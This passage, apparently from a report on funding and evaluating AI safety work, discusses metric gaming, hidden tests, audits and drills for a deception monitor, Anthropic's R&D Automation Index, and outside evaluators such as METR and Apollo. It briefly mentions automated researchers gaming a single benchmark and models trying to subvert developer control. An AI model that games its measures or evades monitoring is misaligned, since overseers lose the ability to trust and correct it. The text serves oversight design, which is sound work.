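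The Kenyan pattern probably applies to safety research, since Anthropic's automated researchers produced something similar when they had only one benchmark to improve. The Kenyan numbers do not carry over, because the prizes were worth less than a month's pay. A non-profit laboratory may depend on a single grant for its survival, so it may be more tempted to game its measures. On the other hand, rival researchers have reasons to rerun a published detector and report that it fails. The Chicago method needs data from thousands of classrooms, so a funder with sixty grants has too little data to rely on it and has to check some results directly.

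### Defences against gaming

A detector can catch every deceptive answer by flagging everything, so the catch rate means little without the false alarm rate. Combining measures guards against gaming when no single trick can raise them all. Developers' logs, an outside team's tests and surprise drills work well together because they come from different people and records. Three benchmarks that use the same AI grader would give much less protection.

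Evaluators can also guard against gaming by keeping some tests hidden. Suppose, with invented figures, that the monitor catches 93% of deceptive answers in a published test and 74% in a hidden one of equal difficulty. The 19-point gap suggests how much of the published score comes from familiarity with the test. Hidden tests become less useful over time because the team learns a little about them from each score, so evaluators should limit the number of attempts and keep replacing old cases.

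The funder can audit a random sample of the results that the team reports itself. If 5 of 100 reported results are false and an auditor checks 10, she has about a 42% chance of finding at least one false result. If she checks 20, the chance is 68%. The team must not know which results she will pick, and it has to keep the raw data for all of them.

A funder can also collect a measure without tying funding to it. For example, she could pay the monitor team a fixed amount to run the drills and publish the results, regardless of how well it does. This never fully separates the results from funding, because the team knows she will remember a bad drill when the grant comes up for renewal. But a team that loses nothing immediately is more likely to report problems early, when it can still fix them.

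Finally, tests need revising as models change and teams learn what the tests contain. The National Academy of Sciences advises updating measures over a programme's life without changing the standard for success. One way to do this is to run the old and new versions side by side for at least a year. Suppose the monitor scores 93 on the old test in the first year, then 95 on the old test and 78 on a new one in the second. If a report gave only the 93 and the 78, the monitor would seem to have got much worse. If it also gave the 95, readers could see that the monitor improved slightly and that the new test is 17 points harder. The funder should publish revision dates in advance, so that nobody can change a test because of an awkward result.

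### When developers measure themselves

All these defences work better when someone outside the team does the measuring, but the team usually has the data. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index illustrates both points. In September 2026 the company reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, and used a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the second-highest level, at which Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

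No outsider could have compiled those records without Anthropic's help, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If a model correctly identified all the work that Claude led but also counted 18% of the rest as Claude-led, the measured share would be 26% when the true share was 10%. A newer model that gave higher ratings would raise the index even if nothing else had changed.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* adds that the company thinks other developers could calculate the same index and have a third party validate it. Validation need not take much effort. If outsiders rated 200 randomly chosen pieces of work and also found that Claude led 26%, the 95% confidence interval would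 be about 20% to 32%, which would rule out a true share of 10%.

The index describes who does the research but doesn't measure whether the research makes anyone safer. Anthropic also published the share of its research computing power that went to safety work, about 6% in one week of July. But computing power is an input, and Anthropic points out that some safety research depends more on people than on computers.

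Reviews by METR, a non-profit evaluator, illustrate what outsiders can add. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument, in its February risk report, that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of other evidence, but did not think the report had shown it.

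METR then spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR itself estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier pace. The first figure is about individual productivity and the second is about the pace of the whole company, but a reader who saw only the first would be badly misled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

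METR's figure is uncertain too. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot resolve this uncertainty themselves. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

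Access to the private version of Anthropic's August report made the most difference on a borderline figure. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version and considered it plausible that it had passed that point. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a judgement nobody could have reached from the public version alone.

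### Outside scrutiny in late 2026

Developers have since begun to give outsiders regular access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. By contrast, SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs approval to publish.

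OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. They cover different parts of its work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the evaluators' own announcements:

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run |
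| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training |

These arrangements are narrower than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

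The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence is less specific. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi finds this plausible but argues that the assessments don't meet Altman's earlier promise. A company can satisfy a loose pledge with whatever arrangement suits it. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by providing for compulsory audits, but the value of even a compulsory audit depends on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor can see.

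All of these efforts concern developers' models, tests and controls. None is designed to measure whether a safety research programme reduced risk compared with what would have happened without it. Transluce comes closest, because it examines whether the results of alignment research at OpenAI are credible. An outside programme like the monitor's would benefit only indirectly. An evaluator working inside a developer could see whether staff use the tool and respond to its warnings, but the funder would have to persuade the developer to include those questions.

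### Independence, access and expertise

An evaluator who needs access has to accept some of the developer's conditions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states these conditions unusually clearly. Transluce takes no payment and controls its report apart from redactions, but OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access, and forbids publication of results about models it uses only internally. The complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will see the findings withheld from the public.

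Complete independence would also have a drawback, because evaluators would see too little of the work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does embedded evaluation, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound. Similarly, an evaluator who saw only the monitor team's papers would never learn that version A's users had stopped reading its warnings.

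The choice of evaluator is also limited because few organisations have the expertise to do the work, which is why METR appears at both companies. If the same evaluator reviews most of the industry, any mistake in its methods will affect every review, and it may hesitate to offend companies whose cooperation it needs. A funder could reduce the risk of repeated mistakes by asking a statistician or safety engineer from another industry to check part of the analysis.

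For the monitor programme, the funder can divide the work. The team and the developer collect the routine figures, because they have the data. An outside evaluator keeps the hidden tests, plants the answers for the drills and audits a random sample of the reported results. The funder chooses the evaluator, pays a fixed fee from a separate budget, and lets the team correct factual errors but not suppress findings. She also needs the developer's written agreement on access before the grant begins, because a developer that already has the tool has little reason to let anyone examine how well it uses the tool.
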